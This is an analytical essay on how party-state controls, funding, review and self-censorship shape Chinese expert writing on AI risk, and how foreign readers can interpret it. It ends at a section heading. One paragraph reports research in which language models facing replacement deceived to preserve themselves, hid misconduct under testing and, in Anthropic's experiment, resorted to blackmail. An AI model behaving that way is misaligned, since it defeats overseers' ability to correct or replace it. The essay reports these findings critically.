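# Political constraints on Chinese analysis of AI risk, and how analysts read it

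## Who writes about AI risk in China, and what readers want to learn from it

Scientists, policy researchers and officials in China write about the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence, including cyberattacks, weapons, political manipulation and loss of control. Loss of control means that an AI system acts against human intentions in ways people cannot stop or correct. Most of these writers work for the party-state (the Chinese Communist Party and the government bodies it directs) or for institutions it supervises. Readers abroad search their work for clues to what China's leaders fear and what limits on AI they might accept.

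Two statements from 2026 are hard to reconcile. In January the party's main newspaper, *People's Daily*, printed *为何全球关注超级人工智能* by 彭 and 曾 (2026), in which its commentator Peng Fei (彭飞) interviewed the scientist Zeng Yi (曾毅). Zeng advised going slightly slower on superintelligence, AI that surpasses people in every respect. In September, after the head of the American AI company Anthropic asked developers to slow down, a foreign ministry spokesperson replied that "fear-mongering" would only disrupt global AI governance, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). The statements may reflect a real disagreement or a single policy that both serve. Readers cannot tell which from the wording alone, because the newspaper, Zeng's employer and the ministry all belong to the party-state.

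Foreign policy arguments rely on readings like these. In June 2025 Thomas Mahnken, of a Washington defence think tank, told a congressional hearing that he suspected there was "no parallel conversation" about AI risk in China. He worried more that the United States would move too slowly. The essay *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, which quotes Mahnken, calls the assumption that no such conversation exists "quite silly" and reviews a decade of Chinese speeches and papers to refute it. Other readers have the more practical need of finding people in China to talk to. *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, a survey from late 2024, aimed to help foreign AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced AI, choose them.

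### The authors and the bodies they answer to

Some of the most official writing comes from institutes inside ministries. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank within the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, has evaluated AI systems since 2018 and manages an alliance of AI companies and universities. Its 2023 paper on governing large models covers sexist stereotypes, AI-assisted cyberattacks and loss of control. The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR) works on foreign affairs, and outside researchers have long identified it as part of the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service. The two institutes probably rank AI risks differently, since one ministry is responsible for developing industry and the other for monitoring adversaries.

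Ministry papers also include risk sections partly by convention. Rogier Creemers, a China scholar at Leiden University, described the usual pattern in *Chinese Assessments of AI*, a 2024 pair of commentaries by Arcesati and Creemers. "State-adjacent experts" study what a new technology can do, set out its gains and dangers, and then recommend how the authorities should guide it. The mere presence of a risk discussion in a CAICT paper is therefore weak evidence of alarm. The specific risks it covers and the official responses it recommends are more informative.

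The national academies report to the State Council, China's cabinet. The Chinese Academy of Sciences runs its own research institutes, including the Institute of Automation, where Zeng works. The Chinese Academy of Engineering is better known for its elected members, called academicians. One of them, Wu Hequan, discussed the risks of AI agents with a Chinese newspaper, and China Daily published an English excerpt as *Humans must keep control of artificial intelligence* (2026). The title of academician is a sign of scientific standing and does not mean that the holder speaks for the government.

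University centres answer first to their universities. At Tsinghua University in Beijing, the Institute for AI International Governance (I-AIIG) does policy research and organises meetings with foreign experts. Xue Lan leads it, and the former diplomat Fu Ying is its honorary chair. Yang Bin, who heads the institute's management committee, is also a vice-chair of Tsinghua's university council, according to *专家学者汇聚香港共商AI全球治理*, a report by 谢 (2026) for the state news agency Xinhua. Fudan University in Shanghai has a Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, which shares staff with the university's think tank, the Fudan Development Institute. Yao Xu, the lead author of the centre's July 2026 report, *全球人工智能治理趋势* by 姚, 江 and colleagues (2026), holds posts in both. The Ministry of Education oversees the two universities, and the party is also present inside them. *Chinese AISI Counterparts*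 quotes Ryan Fedasiuk and two co-authors, who describe extensive party control over university administration, staffing and research priorities.

Unlike all of these, state-backed laboratories build AI models themselves. The Beijing municipal government and the Ministry of Science and Technology fund the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI). Shanghai AI Laboratory, also government-backed, exists mainly to support the Chinese AI industry, yet it has published tests of whether models will help with biological, chemical and cyber weapons.

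A few groups are privately run. The best known abroad is Concordia AI (安远AI), a Beijing organisation that calls itself a social enterprise and publishes regular English surveys of AI safety work in China. It has no parent ministry, but it works with the state. In March 2024, it and CAICT jointly asked companies for examples of good practice in managing the risks of the most advanced models. A private group that wants to influence Chinese policy needs such partners and has reason not to offend them.

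People often belong to several of these groups. Zhang Bo, one of the founders of AI research in China, is an academician of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, a dean at Tsinghua and chief scientist of RealAI, a company that sells protection for AI systems. Huang Tiejun is a professor at Peking University and chairman of BAAI. The affiliation printed under an article is therefore not enough to show in what role the author wrote it.

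### Published writing and internal references

Outsiders see only part of what these people write. Many of the same institutes produce internal references (neican, 内参), which are restricted reports for officials. Xinhua has run such bulletins for decades, and academies, universities and ministry institutes submit their own. A researcher writes a short report, the supervising body decides whether to pass it on, and a senior official who finds it useful may write a comment on it, which institutes prize as proof of influence.

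A Chinese researcher who wants to warn the leadership about a dangerous model can do so through internal reports, and may be more effective that way than by publishing. Researchers also publish for other reasons, such as to inform the public, build a reputation or reach foreigners. A lack of published warnings is therefore poor evidence of indifference, because the discussion may be taking place in internal reports. Those reports may well be franker about policy failures than published work, but their writers are also under pressure, because they are writing for superiors who can help or harm their careers.

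### What anquan means

Even the analysis that is published loses some meaning in English translation. The Chinese word anquan (安全) covers both "safety" from accidents and "security" against threats, including threats to party rule, so an English translator has to choose between them.

Sometimes the context makes clear whether *anquan* means "safety" or "security". In September 2026 Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an essay on six risks from AI. 金融界's *中国国家安全部部长：人工智能发展带来六大风险挑战* (2026) reproduces his warning that hostile forces were using AI-made rumours and deepfakes to threaten China's political, institutional and ideological *anquan*. Business Standard's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026) uses "security" here, because "ideological safety" means nothing in English. None of Chen's six headings is loss of control. Rao (2026), in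 *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*, reported that Beijing was issuing warnings while dismissing American ones, but the two sides were largely warning about different things.

Anquan is harder to translate in Zeng's interview. China Daily's English version, *Superintelligence development* (2026), gives his central demand as "Safety must be the first priority". With "security", the sentence would seem to be about guarding the technology from spies. The same translation later uses "security" for anquan when the subject is privacy leaks and disinformation. Zeng then praises China for coordinating development and anquan, a fixed official phrase (tifa, 提法), which China Daily translates as "development and safety". Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026) renders the foreign ministry's pairing as "development and security".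 "Safety" makes the government appear to endorse Zeng's whole programme, while "security" makes him appear to be deferring to a general policy before making his own point. The Chinese phrase allows both readings, which may suit a scientist who wants to raise loss of control under a heading the party already approves.

The foreign ministry also promised in September to keep AI "safe, reliable and controllable". Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, has argued that the party historically used the phrase to refer mainly to national security and sovereign control over AI, and much less to the technical safety of the systems. An English reader, though, is likely to take it as a technical promise about how a system behaves. Tests of AI models mix the meanings too. The "Safety and values" category of BAAI's evaluation platform, FlagEval, tests both whether a model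 produces material for cyberattacks and whether it "maliciously slanders the CCP".

Wagner, Siddiqui, Godek and colleagues (2025), in *China x AI Reference list*, warn that the official English versions of Chinese government documents sometimes differ from the originals in ways that matter, so analysts cannot rely on them to settle whether anquan means "safety" or "security". It is safest to leave the word untranslated at first and identify what is in danger in the passage, and from what. "Safety" is right if the harm comes from a system that its own developers cannot correct, and "security" is right if it comes from a foreign intelligence service. Some passages mention no harm, so translators can only guess which word fits.

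### Four questions inside "is it sincere?"

A sincere assessment is a published judgement of risk that its author believes. Positioning is writing chosen for its effect on foreign or domestic readers, whether or not the author believes it. The two can overlap, as when a newspaper prints an honest warning because the warning is useful. People who ask whether a Chinese text is sincere may want to know whether the author believes it, but often they want to know whether the author's institute holds the same view, whether the text predicts government policy, or whether it is true, and each of these questions needs its own evidence.

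A long record is usually the best evidence of what an expert believes. Huang was writing about machines that might surpass the human brain in 2015, when there was little to gain from the subject. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* acknowledges that some experts take up AI safety to join a global class of visionaries, and considers this more likely the more recent and superficial their engagement is. It also acknowledges that prominent people may sometimes repeat a message because they were told to. But experts have considerable freedom to speak where the leadership has not yet settled on a view, so the topics they choose are some evidence of what they think.

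An institute's research does not always reflect its leader's views on AI risk. Huang signed the 2023 open letter that asked developers to pause work on models larger than GPT-4 for six months, and he has since called for more investment in defences against AI, but BAAI, which he heads, has not become a major producer of safety research. Zhou Bowen, who directs Shanghai AI Laboratory, argues that safety should advance at the same rate as capability, and his laboratory has one of the largest groups of safety researchers in China. The two men express similar views, but readers can infer much about the organisation only from Zhou's.

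A shared view of the danger doesn't lead to a shared policy either. In 2021 Huang and Gao Wen, the director of Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen, wrote a paper with five others on the security risks of artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most of what people can. Huang later signed the pause letter. Gao, who now sits on a national advisory committee on AI, told a Hong Kong forum in December 2026 that "Development is paramount" (Faisal 2026, *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research*, citing the South China Morning Post). Both may still agree with the 2021 paper despite their different positions on policy.

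Official documents can also express a concern that later policy drafts leave out. In February 2024, TC260, the committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards, issued guidance encouraging companies to consider "long-term risks" from AI such as deception and self-improvement. That May, it published the first draft of a national standard based on the guidance, a more authoritative kind of document, and omitted that language. In September, it included loss of control in its voluntary risk framework. The February guidance therefore did not predict the content of the May draft, though the concern it expressed may have been sincere.

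Whether a claim is true does not depend on the speaker's motives. Zhang's post at RealAI gives him a reason to stress danger. In 2022 he said that people had already lost control of neural networks while the machines' intelligence was still rudimentary. Saying so may help RealAI's business, but other engineers can test this by measuring how easily small changes to an input mislead a network, and they will get the same result whoever employs Zhang. Checking can also show that a claim is weak. In mid-2025 Huang said that the pause letter was why OpenAI had not yet released GPT-5. OpenAI had released several other major models in the meantime, including o1, its first reasoning model, so his explanation is implausible even if he believed it.

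Zeng made such a claim in a *People's Daily* interview. He said research had found that leading language models facing replacement used deception to preserve themselves, and that models hid misconduct when they recognised a test. Readers can compare his summary with the experiments without a theory of why the newspaper printed the interview. In 2025 Anthropic gave models from several developers control of email at a fictional company and let them discover that they were about to be replaced. Some of them resorted to blackmail. This supports Zeng on what models can do in a scenario designed to elicit such behaviour, but it does not show how often they behave this way in ordinary use, a limit his short summary omits.

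The same method doesn't work for much of what Zeng said about superintelligence, which he expects to be close to a living being with a will of its own, because no such system exists to test. Readers of a forecast like that have to rely on the forecaster's judgement, so it matters a great deal whether he was free to say what he thought.

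## How the party-state directs and limits think tanks

Published rules set out many of the limits on Chinese researchers. In January 2015, the central offices of the party and the State Council released instructions, dated 2014, on building "new-type think tanks with Chinese characteristics". Usually known as the Opinions, they apply to every sort of institute, from research units inside ministries to private groups. DigiChina's English version, *CCP General Office and State Council General Office Opinions* (2015), calls for "Party management of think tanks" and makes serving party and government decisions the purpose of research. It also requires think tanks to "send China's voice out on the international stage" and add to the country's discourse power, the party's term for the ability to shape how other countries discuss an issue. The Opinions call for "bold exploration" and debate between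 academic viewpoints as well, but give no guidance for cases where exploration leads away from the party's position.

The Opinions show what the leadership wanted in 2014. The fullest account of what happened next is *Whispering Advice, Roaring Praises* (Grünberg and Stec, 2024), a study for MERICS, a Berlin institute that researches China. Grünberg and Stec found more than 1,900 active think tanks, most of them public bodies. They report that these institutes increasingly support official policy in public and keep their critical advice for officials. They worked from party and government documents, profiles of four well-known institutes and selected quotations in the media. This is good evidence about the institutes' rules and roles, but weaker evidence that their private advice differs from their public statements. The study did not compare an institute's internal reports with its public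 ones, so the size of the gap is unknown.

A 2022 Chinese directory listed 1,928 think tanks, and later writers still rely on that count. *Chinese Think Tanks in the Xi Jinping Era and Implications for Indian Engagement*, from the Indian think tank CSEP, compares it with a figure of 429 for 2012. The earlier figure comes from an American index, so some of the apparent growth may only reflect a different way of counting.

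### Who chooses the topic

Officials choose many of the topics that think tanks study. Under the Opinions, central party and government bodies regularly announce what they need to know and obtain it through tenders, purchases, joint projects or direct commissions. Senior leaders can also request a study, sometimes with funding, in the written comments (pishi, 批示) they make on reports. Grünberg and Stec cite research on urban transport and background notes for a meeting with foreign visitors. A ministry institute may therefore have written a paper on AI risk because the ministry asked for it, and readers often cannot tell whether it did.

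University researchers have more choice. Many apply to the National Social Science Fund (国家社会科学基金), which publishes broad priorities each year. Its key research directions for 2026 begin with Xi Jinping's political thought and list "AI development and governance" much further down, next to the ethics of science and technology. The Fund asks applicants to write their own titles rather than copy one from the list. The list does not mention loss of control, but a proposal about it would fit under "governance" as easily as one about copyright.

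Other programmes of the same Fund leave applicants less room to choose a subject. The Fund's 2026 topic guide for major projects in education describes the method as "set-title composition" (命题作文), the term for a school essay on a given subject, although applicants may still propose their own. In its 2024 call for bids, the office that runs the Fund offered 375 set topics as major projects, each worth 600,000 to 800,000 yuan (全国哲学社会科学工作办公室, 2024). An acknowledgement of the Fund can therefore mean either that the author proposed the subject or that an official set it. The type of project usually shows which is more likely.

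### What a grant implies: a paper on AI and nuclear weapons

Su Ruolin and Jia Kai (2025), both associate professors at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, acknowledge such a grant in *跨越核技术类比陷阱*, a journal article that argues against treating AI like nuclear technology. A first-page note describes the article as an interim result of Fund youth project 24CGJ007. Su and Jia thank the journal's anonymous reviewers and take sole responsibility for the text.

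Su and Jia argue that nuclear technology and AI spread differently. Nuclear weapons came out of secret laboratories and need scarce materials, such as uranium and plutonium, which inspectors can track. AI depends on open research and has uses that nobody can list in advance. Nuclear regulators know what the danger is, even if they don't know where all of it lies, whereas AI regulators and developers share what Su and Jia call "common ignorance" (共同无知) of which harms will occur. They conclude that controls built for nuclear technology would hold back AI's benefits and still miss many of its dangers. They also reject the comparison of today's rivalry with the Cold War. They criticise the American export controls of January 2025 as an attempted technological blockade, and offer the open models of the Chinese company DeepSeek as proof that it cannot work. They want scholars to calm public fears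 and governments to avoid making policy out of fear.

Much of this suits Beijing, the main target of the export controls, but the terms of the grant give little reason to think that it paid for the conclusion. The project number suggests that the grant came from the 2024 round. In its answers to applicants' questions that year, the Fund (2024) promised only general guidance, with no list of topics for each discipline, so the grant holder probably proposed the subject. The sum was also modest. Hong Kong Baptist University's notice to its staff (2024) gives 200,000 yuan, or about 28,000 US dollars, for a youth project. The Fund supports a wide range of work. Zhejiang University's list of its 2025 grants (浙江大学, 2025) includes a project on whether courts can explain the decisions of judicial AI and a study of the French fashion for China in the eighteenth century.

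The grant does show that the proposal passed a political test as well as an academic one. The official call for that round, 全国哲学社会科学工作办公室's *2024年国家社会科学基金年度项目申报公告* (2024), required applicants to keep to "the correct political direction". A proposal to study the party's own use of AI as a danger to citizens would be unlikely to pass. This test rules out some questions before research begins, which is different from dictating answers to the rest. An article reported as the result of a grant may also have little to do with the funded project. In 2026 the Fund forbade grantees to report unrelated publications as project results, which suggests that some had been doing so.

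The article also contains arguments that do little for the government. Su and Jia warn that concentrating resources on AI could cause a country to miss the next important technology. They also argue against treating AI mainly as a matter of national security, which is how the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, was presenting it a year later. Readers can check the weakest part of Su and Jia's case without knowing who paid for the article. They write that AI is hard to control because its technical threshold is fairly low, yet they also note that computing power became a bottleneck once large language models arrived. That bottleneck is why people who favour the nuclear comparison see specialised chips as the equivalent of uranium.

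### Who supervises the institute

The Opinions make the body that manages an institute responsible for supervising it. That body must guarantee that "all activities" follow the party's line and policies. How closely it watches depends on the kind of institute. Grünberg and Stec describe the research units inside party and government bodies as the most controlled, with party secretaries in charge, but also the closest to decisions. Frank discussion may take place inside them, out of public view. CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank, belongs to this group.

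University centres have more freedom from day to day. Grünberg and Stec give the example of the Chongyang Institute at Renmin University in Beijing, which gets most of its funding from a private investment company. They judge that the university's party committee probably has little effect on the institute's daily management or research topics, though it can veto an activity or start disciplinary proceedings. Tsinghua's AI governance institute, I-AIIG, is also part of a university and probably works under similar conditions. A veto can affect what people propose even if the committee seldom uses it, and so can the fear of punishment.

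Since 2017, private think tanks that register as civil organisations have needed an official sponsor as well as the approval of the civil affairs ministry. The sponsor reviews their political work, staffing, seminars and foreign contacts, and an institute that loses its sponsor can lose its registration. The best-known think tank to close as political controls tightened is the Unirule Institute of Economics, which five professors founded in 1993 to promote market reform. The authorities forced it to close in 2019. Unirule criticised the basis of economic policy, which AI safety groups do not do, so its closure is better evidence of the harshest penalty a think tank can face than of the risk of publishing a paper on dangerous models.

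Foreign policy institutes also come under the party's central foreign affairs office, according to *Think Tanks in China's Foreign Policymaking* (Wu, 2025). Wu describes their position as "guided autonomy", meaning that they have little say over political aims but some freedom in describing foreign countries and suggesting particular policies. An institute writing about American AI policy may therefore be much freer to report what the US government is doing than to conclude that China should change its own goals in response.

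The Opinions promised simpler approval for foreign exchanges and conferences. But according to Grünberg and Stec, prominent Chinese researchers complained at a seminar in Beijing in October 2023 that permission to travel or meet foreigners had become harder to get. They added that having to repeat official messages made them less persuasive abroad. These researchers were able to say this at a public event, so they have some freedom to criticise how the system works, at least when they argue that it serves the party's aims badly.

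### What has to be cleared before publication

Under the clearest restriction in the Opinions, a think tank needs permission to publish research that a party committee or government body has commissioned, or that involves national security, scientific secrets or commercial secrets. Clients in other countries also keep commissioned reports private, and most governments restrict classified research. In China, however, the restriction applies to institutes that do much of their work for the state, and national security is a very broad category. It would plausibly include a test of whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon, or a study of weaknesses in Chinese AI systems that foreign hackers could exploit.

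Researchers do much of the checking of grant-funded work themselves. In 2026 the Fund made each project's leader responsible for the political direction, as well as the academic quality, of anything the team published in the project's name. It also required an expert appraisal of the final result before publication. Researchers who published without one would, with some exceptions, forfeit their funding agreement. Journals then conduct their own review. Su and Jia, for example, thank anonymous referees in their article. Several people, starting with the author, have therefore usually had a chance to make or request changes before an article is published.

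The leadership's slogan for the arrangement, which the Opinions repeat, is "research without forbidden zones, and propaganda with discipline". Researchers are less free than the first half implies, because the funding rules apply political criteria before the research starts. But the slogan's distinction between research and what researchers tell the public does explain why an institute might discuss a failure of Chinese AI policy in an internal reference and leave it out of the public version. Outsiders cannot judge how often this happens to work on AI risk, because there is rarely a public record of a paper that reviewers stop.

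### What earns a reward

Officials also shape research through what they reward. The Opinions call for institutes to judge results by the views of other scholars, the public and the "user", who for policy research is normally an official. They also link pay to duties and achievements, and name "virtue, ability and contribution" as the standards for judging staff. Grünberg and Stec describe institutes competing for leaders' approving comments on their reports. As premier, Li Keqiang reportedly approved of some reports by Hu Angang, an economist at Tsinghua.

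The largest rewards are status and office. Yin Hejun was deputy party secretary of the Chinese Academy of Sciences before becoming minister of science and technology. The party has also given 29 institutes the title of "national high-end think tank", although the target in the Opinions was 50 to 100. The title connects an institute to the party's publicity department and gives its reports a route to the top leaders. The list that Grünberg and Stec reproduce includes CICIR, the foreign affairs institute linked to the security ministry, and the academies of sciences and engineering. It omits CAICT and I-AIIG, even though they have been among the most influential institutes on AI rules. Ranking Chinese writing on AI by the official title alone would therefore put some of the most useful authors too low.

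### How expert advice reaches AI rules

The most detailed account of that influence is Matt Sheehan's *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (2023). Sheehan traced the terms and requirements of finished regulations back through state media, academic writing and company proposals. In the process he describes, an event such as the success of ChatGPT creates a problem. Party ideology and Xi Jinping's stated priorities shape how officials understand it. Scholars, journalists and companies propose answers, and ministries turn some of these into rules, often after sending ideas back for more discussion. Sheehan found little sign that Xi had directed the details of the early AI regulations.

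China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, wrote most of those drafts. It often brought in experts from institutes under other ministries, and CAICT's staff worked closely with it. Outside ideas also changed the rules. The regulator began its 2021 rules on recommendation algorithms because the party feared losing control of the news people saw online. Meanwhile, journalists and academics had documented how delivery companies' algorithms pushed couriers into dangerous work, and the final rules included protections for those workers. The technology company Tencent promoted the neutral term "deep synthesis" to replace "deepfakes", and officials adopted it in the 2022 rules on AI-made images, sound and text. Sheehan's later paper, *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (2024), again gives journalism and company proposals a large role in shaping the rules.

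Because this method works backwards from ideas that succeeded, it cannot show how many good proposals officials ignored. A match between an institute's paper and a later rule also doesn't prove that the paper influenced the rule, since the ministry may have asked for the paper to justify a decision it had already made. The couriers are a stronger case than most because their working conditions had little to do with the regulator's original purpose.

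Officials need this help because they often lack technical expertise. When staff of the internet regulator first met companies to discuss the algorithms they had to register, they reportedly "displayed little understanding of the technical details", and the companies resorted to metaphors. An adviser who misleads such officials may leave them with a rule that fails in public. The regulator's April 2023 draft on generative AI came close to this by requiring providers to ensure that both training data and a chatbot's answers were "true and accurate". No developer could guarantee that, since language models sometimes invent facts. An institute that wants the next commission has good reason to point out such a mistake privately, before the minister's name is attached to it.

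Think tanks have the strongest incentive to be accurate when errors show quickly. Officials soon learn whether a labelling rule works, but they might wait years to learn whether an institute's report on loss of control of AI was right, and its author may have moved on by then. In the meantime, the report may be well received because it supports what the ministry already wants. Internal advice is therefore probably most reliable on technical questions and less reliable on distant risks, even when nobody censors it.

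### Rival ministries and disagreement in print

These controls do not produce uniform views, partly because the bodies that exercise them compete. Sheehan quotes a description of China's ministries as a "fractious and highly competitive group", each trying to get its policies adopted at higher levels. The internet regulator led on AI because the first rules concerned online content. The science ministry, which had been prominent in earlier AI plans and ethics principles, did not sign the rules on recommendation algorithms or deep synthesis. Sheehan expected the industry ministry to gain influence as regulation moved from online content to industrial uses. This rivalry gives experts more than one ministry that might take up their ideas. When authors at two institutes disagree, policy is probably unsettled, but each may simply be arguing for their own institute's ministry, so the disagreement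 is weak evidence that either is independent.

Experts also disagree in public. The April 2023 draft set off an unusually active debate in workshops and academic writing, and companies lobbied against parts of it. The final version, released that summer, was much less restrictive. But the debate was over how to keep content controls without crushing a young industry, and Sheehan does not describe anyone arguing that the party should give them up. He found more room for debate on AI than on a subject like Taiwan, but few participants willing to go against party ideology.

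Su and Jia's article shows that scholars also disagree over international policy. Su and Jia cite a 2023 article by Zhu Rongsheng and other Chinese scholars for the view that China and the United States could learn from Soviet-American efforts to prevent nuclear proliferation, then call the comparison misleading. Both positions appeared in Chinese journals, and a foreign reader who found only one could easily have taken it for China's view.

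Grünberg and Stec found bolder disagreement on a more sensitive subject. Feng Yujun, a Russia specialist then at Fudan University, repeatedly criticised the invasion of Ukraine and urged China to keep its distance from Moscow, although official policy leaned towards Russia. Grünberg and Stec offer several explanations: Feng may have spoken out of courage, the authorities may have tolerated his criticism because it was useful, or they may have arranged it to make Chinese debate look more open. His articles would read much the same in each case, so the texts alone don't show which explanation is right. The first needs the fewest assumptions, but it would be more convincing if Feng had suffered consequences for speaking.

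In 2023, Sheehan thought debate on AI was lively partly because the subject was technical and so new that ministries and state companies had not yet spent decades building up interests to defend. AI is less new now, so that second reason has become weaker.

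## Self-censorship and what it removes from AI risk analysis

Self-censorship happens before a text reaches official reviewers, when an author leaves out or softens a view to avoid punishment without being told to in that case. This leaves no record, so outsiders have to work out indirectly how common it is and which AI risks it affects.

### Why vague limits make authors cautious

Perry Link, an American scholar of Chinese literature, compared Chinese censorship to a giant snake coiled in a chandelier in his well-known 2002 essay *China: The Anaconda in the Chandelier* (carried by ChinaFile). The snake seldom moves, but its silent message is "You yourself decide" (quoted in the Taipei Times, 2024), and the people below adjust their behaviour.

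Link's examples included Gao Zhan and Li Shaomin, whom the authorities accused of spying and of collecting "internal" documents. Many other scholars used such documents, and some bookstores sold them openly, so nobody could tell what the two had done differently. Link argued that the authorities keep accusations vague on purpose, because vagueness frightens more people. Anyone who studies Chinese AI policy using internal references faces similar uncertainty.

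Vague limits can make authors more cautious than clear limits would. If what an author might write about AI is ranked from 1 (harmless) to 10 (reckless), and everyone knows that the authorities punish only what is above 8, authors can safely go as far as 8. But if the limit is equally likely to be 4, 5, 6, 7 or 8, writing at level 8 is safe only one time in five, while writing at level 4 is always safe. An author who could lose a career will probably stay near 4, even if the authorities would have tolerated much more. Punishment can therefore be rare and still deter authors, provided that it is severe and hard to predict.

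Editors and colleagues face the same uncertainty and add their own caution. *Research Constraints and Scholarly Response* (Ito, Lim and colleagues, 2026) lists cautious publishers and signals from peers among the causes of self-censorship by scholars in China. Link said in 2024 that what begins as fear later comes to feel natural. An author at that stage might honestly deny holding anything back.

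### What happened to Zhu Hengpeng

Zhu Hengpeng (朱恒鹏) was deputy director of the Institute of Economics at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a leading state think tank, for about a decade. *Top Economist in China Vanishes After Private WeChat Comments* (Wall Street Journal, September 2024) reported that the authorities had investigated him, detained him and removed him from his posts. He had allegedly criticised Xi Jinping's management of the economy in a private group on WeChat, China's main messaging app.

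Zhu's position at the academy is well established, but his detention and the reason for it are less certain because the Journal relied on unnamed sources. Many outlets repeated the story but added little confirmation. *Top Chinese economist disappears after criticising Xi Jinping in private chat*, a Guardian article carried by AOL, dates the detention to April 2024 and cites the Journal. Freedom House's *Beijing's economic censorship, prominent Uyghur scholar jailed* also relies on the Journal and says it is unclear exactly what Zhu said.

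The story could frighten Zhu's colleagues even if some details were wrong. According to investingLive's *China top government economic adviser disappears after criticism of Xi Jinping* (2024), the investigation coincided with a discipline campaign at the academy. Party members in senior posts had to sign pledges, and the academy reminded them of ten prohibitions, including one on publishing "improper" material. But Zhu's alleged offence was criticising Xi, so his case gives AI researchers a strong reason to avoid blaming the leadership and a much weaker one to avoid writing about dangerous models.

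A better-documented case began on 29 January 2026, when two journalists, Liu and Wu, published a report on WeChat accusing an official in Sichuan province of corruption. The authorities then arrested them. The Committee to Protect Journalists (CPJ), an American press freedom group, called for their release. It saw a screenshot of messages in which an official had urged Liu to take the matter to the authorities instead of publishing it (CPJ 2026). When reporters asked about the arrests, a foreign ministry spokesperson said that judicial bodies handle cases according to law. The arrests give researchers who find faults in government AI systems another reason to report them only internally.

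### How a list experiment works

Asking people directly whether they hide their opinions is of little use, because they can hide that too. Political scientists often use a list experiment instead, which lets people express a view without revealing that they personally hold it.

Suppose a researcher wants to know how many people support the government, and randomly divides 20 people into two equal groups. Everyone in the first group sees three harmless statements, such as "I enjoy cooking", and reports how many they agree with, but not which ones. The average is 1.5. The second group sees the same three statements plus "I support the government", and its average is 2.2.

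Because people were assigned to the two groups at random, the groups should be roughly alike, and the fourth statement should account for the difference of 0.7. That means an estimated 70% support the government. If 90% say they do when asked openly, the gap of 20 percentage points is an estimate of the share hiding their real view.

Someone who answers "two" has not revealed their view of the government. The protection fails for people who agree with all four statements or with none, so researchers choose the harmless statements so that few people will accept all of them or reject all of them. They also need far more than 20 people, because the difference between such small groups could easily be due to chance.

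### What the Chinese surveys found

Robinson and Tannenberg (2018), in *Self-Censorship in Authoritarian States*, used four such lists in an online survey in China. Support for the political system was 16 to 22 points higher when they asked openly than when they used the lists. Their 2019 version put the gap at 25 points for confidence in the central government, according to *Making the List* (Nicholson and Huang, 2023). Nicholson and Huang ran their own online survey in 2018. Two more online surveys followed in June and November 2020, each of about 2,000 people chosen to match the census on age, gender, income and province. An earlier face-to-face survey, from 2012–13, found almost no gap.

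| Survey | Question | Asked openly | List estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face to face, 2012–13 | Trust in the central government | 92% | 88% |
| Online, 2018 (Nicholson and Huang) | Trust in the central government | 90% | 77% |
| Online, 2018 (Nicholson and Huang) | Trust in local government | 72% | 67% |
| Online, 2018 (Nicholson and Huang) | Support for ending the presidential term limit | 60% | 37% |
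| Online, 2020 | Support for Xi Jinping | about 95% | 65–70% |
| Online, 2020 | China's system of government is best | 85–89% | just over 50% |

The main objection to these figures comes from research in Russia. People tend to undercount when a list gets longer, which makes any fourth item look less popular than it is. In *Is Putin's popularity (still) real?*, Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues (2023) checked for this with a placebo list about Fidel Castro, the late Cuban leader, whom Russians had no obvious reason to fear discussing. In March 2021, 56% of Russians said openly that they supported Castro, but the list estimate was 34%. That 22-point gap is about as large as the gaps they found for Vladimir Putin, so they concluded that Putin was probably about as popular as ordinary polls suggested.

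Many of the Chinese gaps are of similar size, so undercounting may explain part of them. The comparison that put concealment in China at nearly three times the Russian level is also less reliable, because it set the 2020 surveys against a Russian figure from 2015, and by 2021 the gaps for Putin had reached 23 points.

People who fear that the state monitors online surveys may hide their views even on a list. If they do, real support is lower than the estimates. Fear may not be the only motive, however. Nicholson and Huang found that people who adjust their behaviour to impress others were especially likely to overstate their trust in the central government, which suggests that deference and good manners also contribute. Their survey found a gap of only 5 points for local government but 23 for the term limit. Undercounting alone should affect both, so the term limit may have been the more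 sensitive subject, but the margins of error are too wide to be sure.

A different method supports the view that some people conceal their opinions. It compares how often people answer "don't know" or refuse to answer on questions about the government and on questions about harmless subjects. In surveys from 2001, 2007 and 2012, China had some of the largest differences among authoritarian countries. This method doesn't involve counting statements, so it avoids the problem that Frye and colleagues found. Together, the studies make it likely that many Chinese people hide political opinions, but how many is very uncertain.

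### What this implies for AI experts

No known list experiment covers Chinese AI experts, and a useful one would be hard to run. Nicholson and Huang's estimate of trust in the central government came from about 1,000 people and had a margin of error of plus or minus 20 points. The margin is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size, so with 100 AI experts it would be about 65 points, which would leave almost any answer possible.

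The general surveys don't settle whether experts hide their views more than other people do. Robinson and Tannenberg found more self-censorship among wealthy and urban respondents, which describes many AI professors in Beijing and Shanghai. The 2020 surveys found no consistent difference by income or between urban and rural respondents. These surveys asked whether people support their leaders, and someone might lie about that while writing honestly about AI.

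Surveys of scholars come closer to measuring self-censorship, but the largest ones cover people outside mainland China. *Repressive Experiences among China Scholars* (Greitens and Truex, 2019) surveyed 562 social scientists who study China from abroad or from Hong Kong. Two-thirds thought their research was sensitive, although 68% had never received a direct sign that it was. More respondents reported that someone had warned a colleague about their work (12%) than reported being warned themselves (9%). This fits Link's account of people guessing where the limit lies, even among scholars who mostly had less to lose than those on the mainland.

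Foreigners who publish in China also commonly face direct controls. Ito, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Researching China from Japan*, found that 21.8% of the Japan-based scholars they surveyed had faced problems such as censorship or demands for prior approval when presenting or publishing there. There is less evidence about scholars who work in China. Jiang, who interviewed ten professors in mainland China, Hong Kong and Macau, describes a system in which student informants help the party control what teachers say. Ten interviews can illustrate how such pressure works, but they can't establish how many AI researchers change their papers because of it.

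### Omission, softening and displacement in a Fudan report

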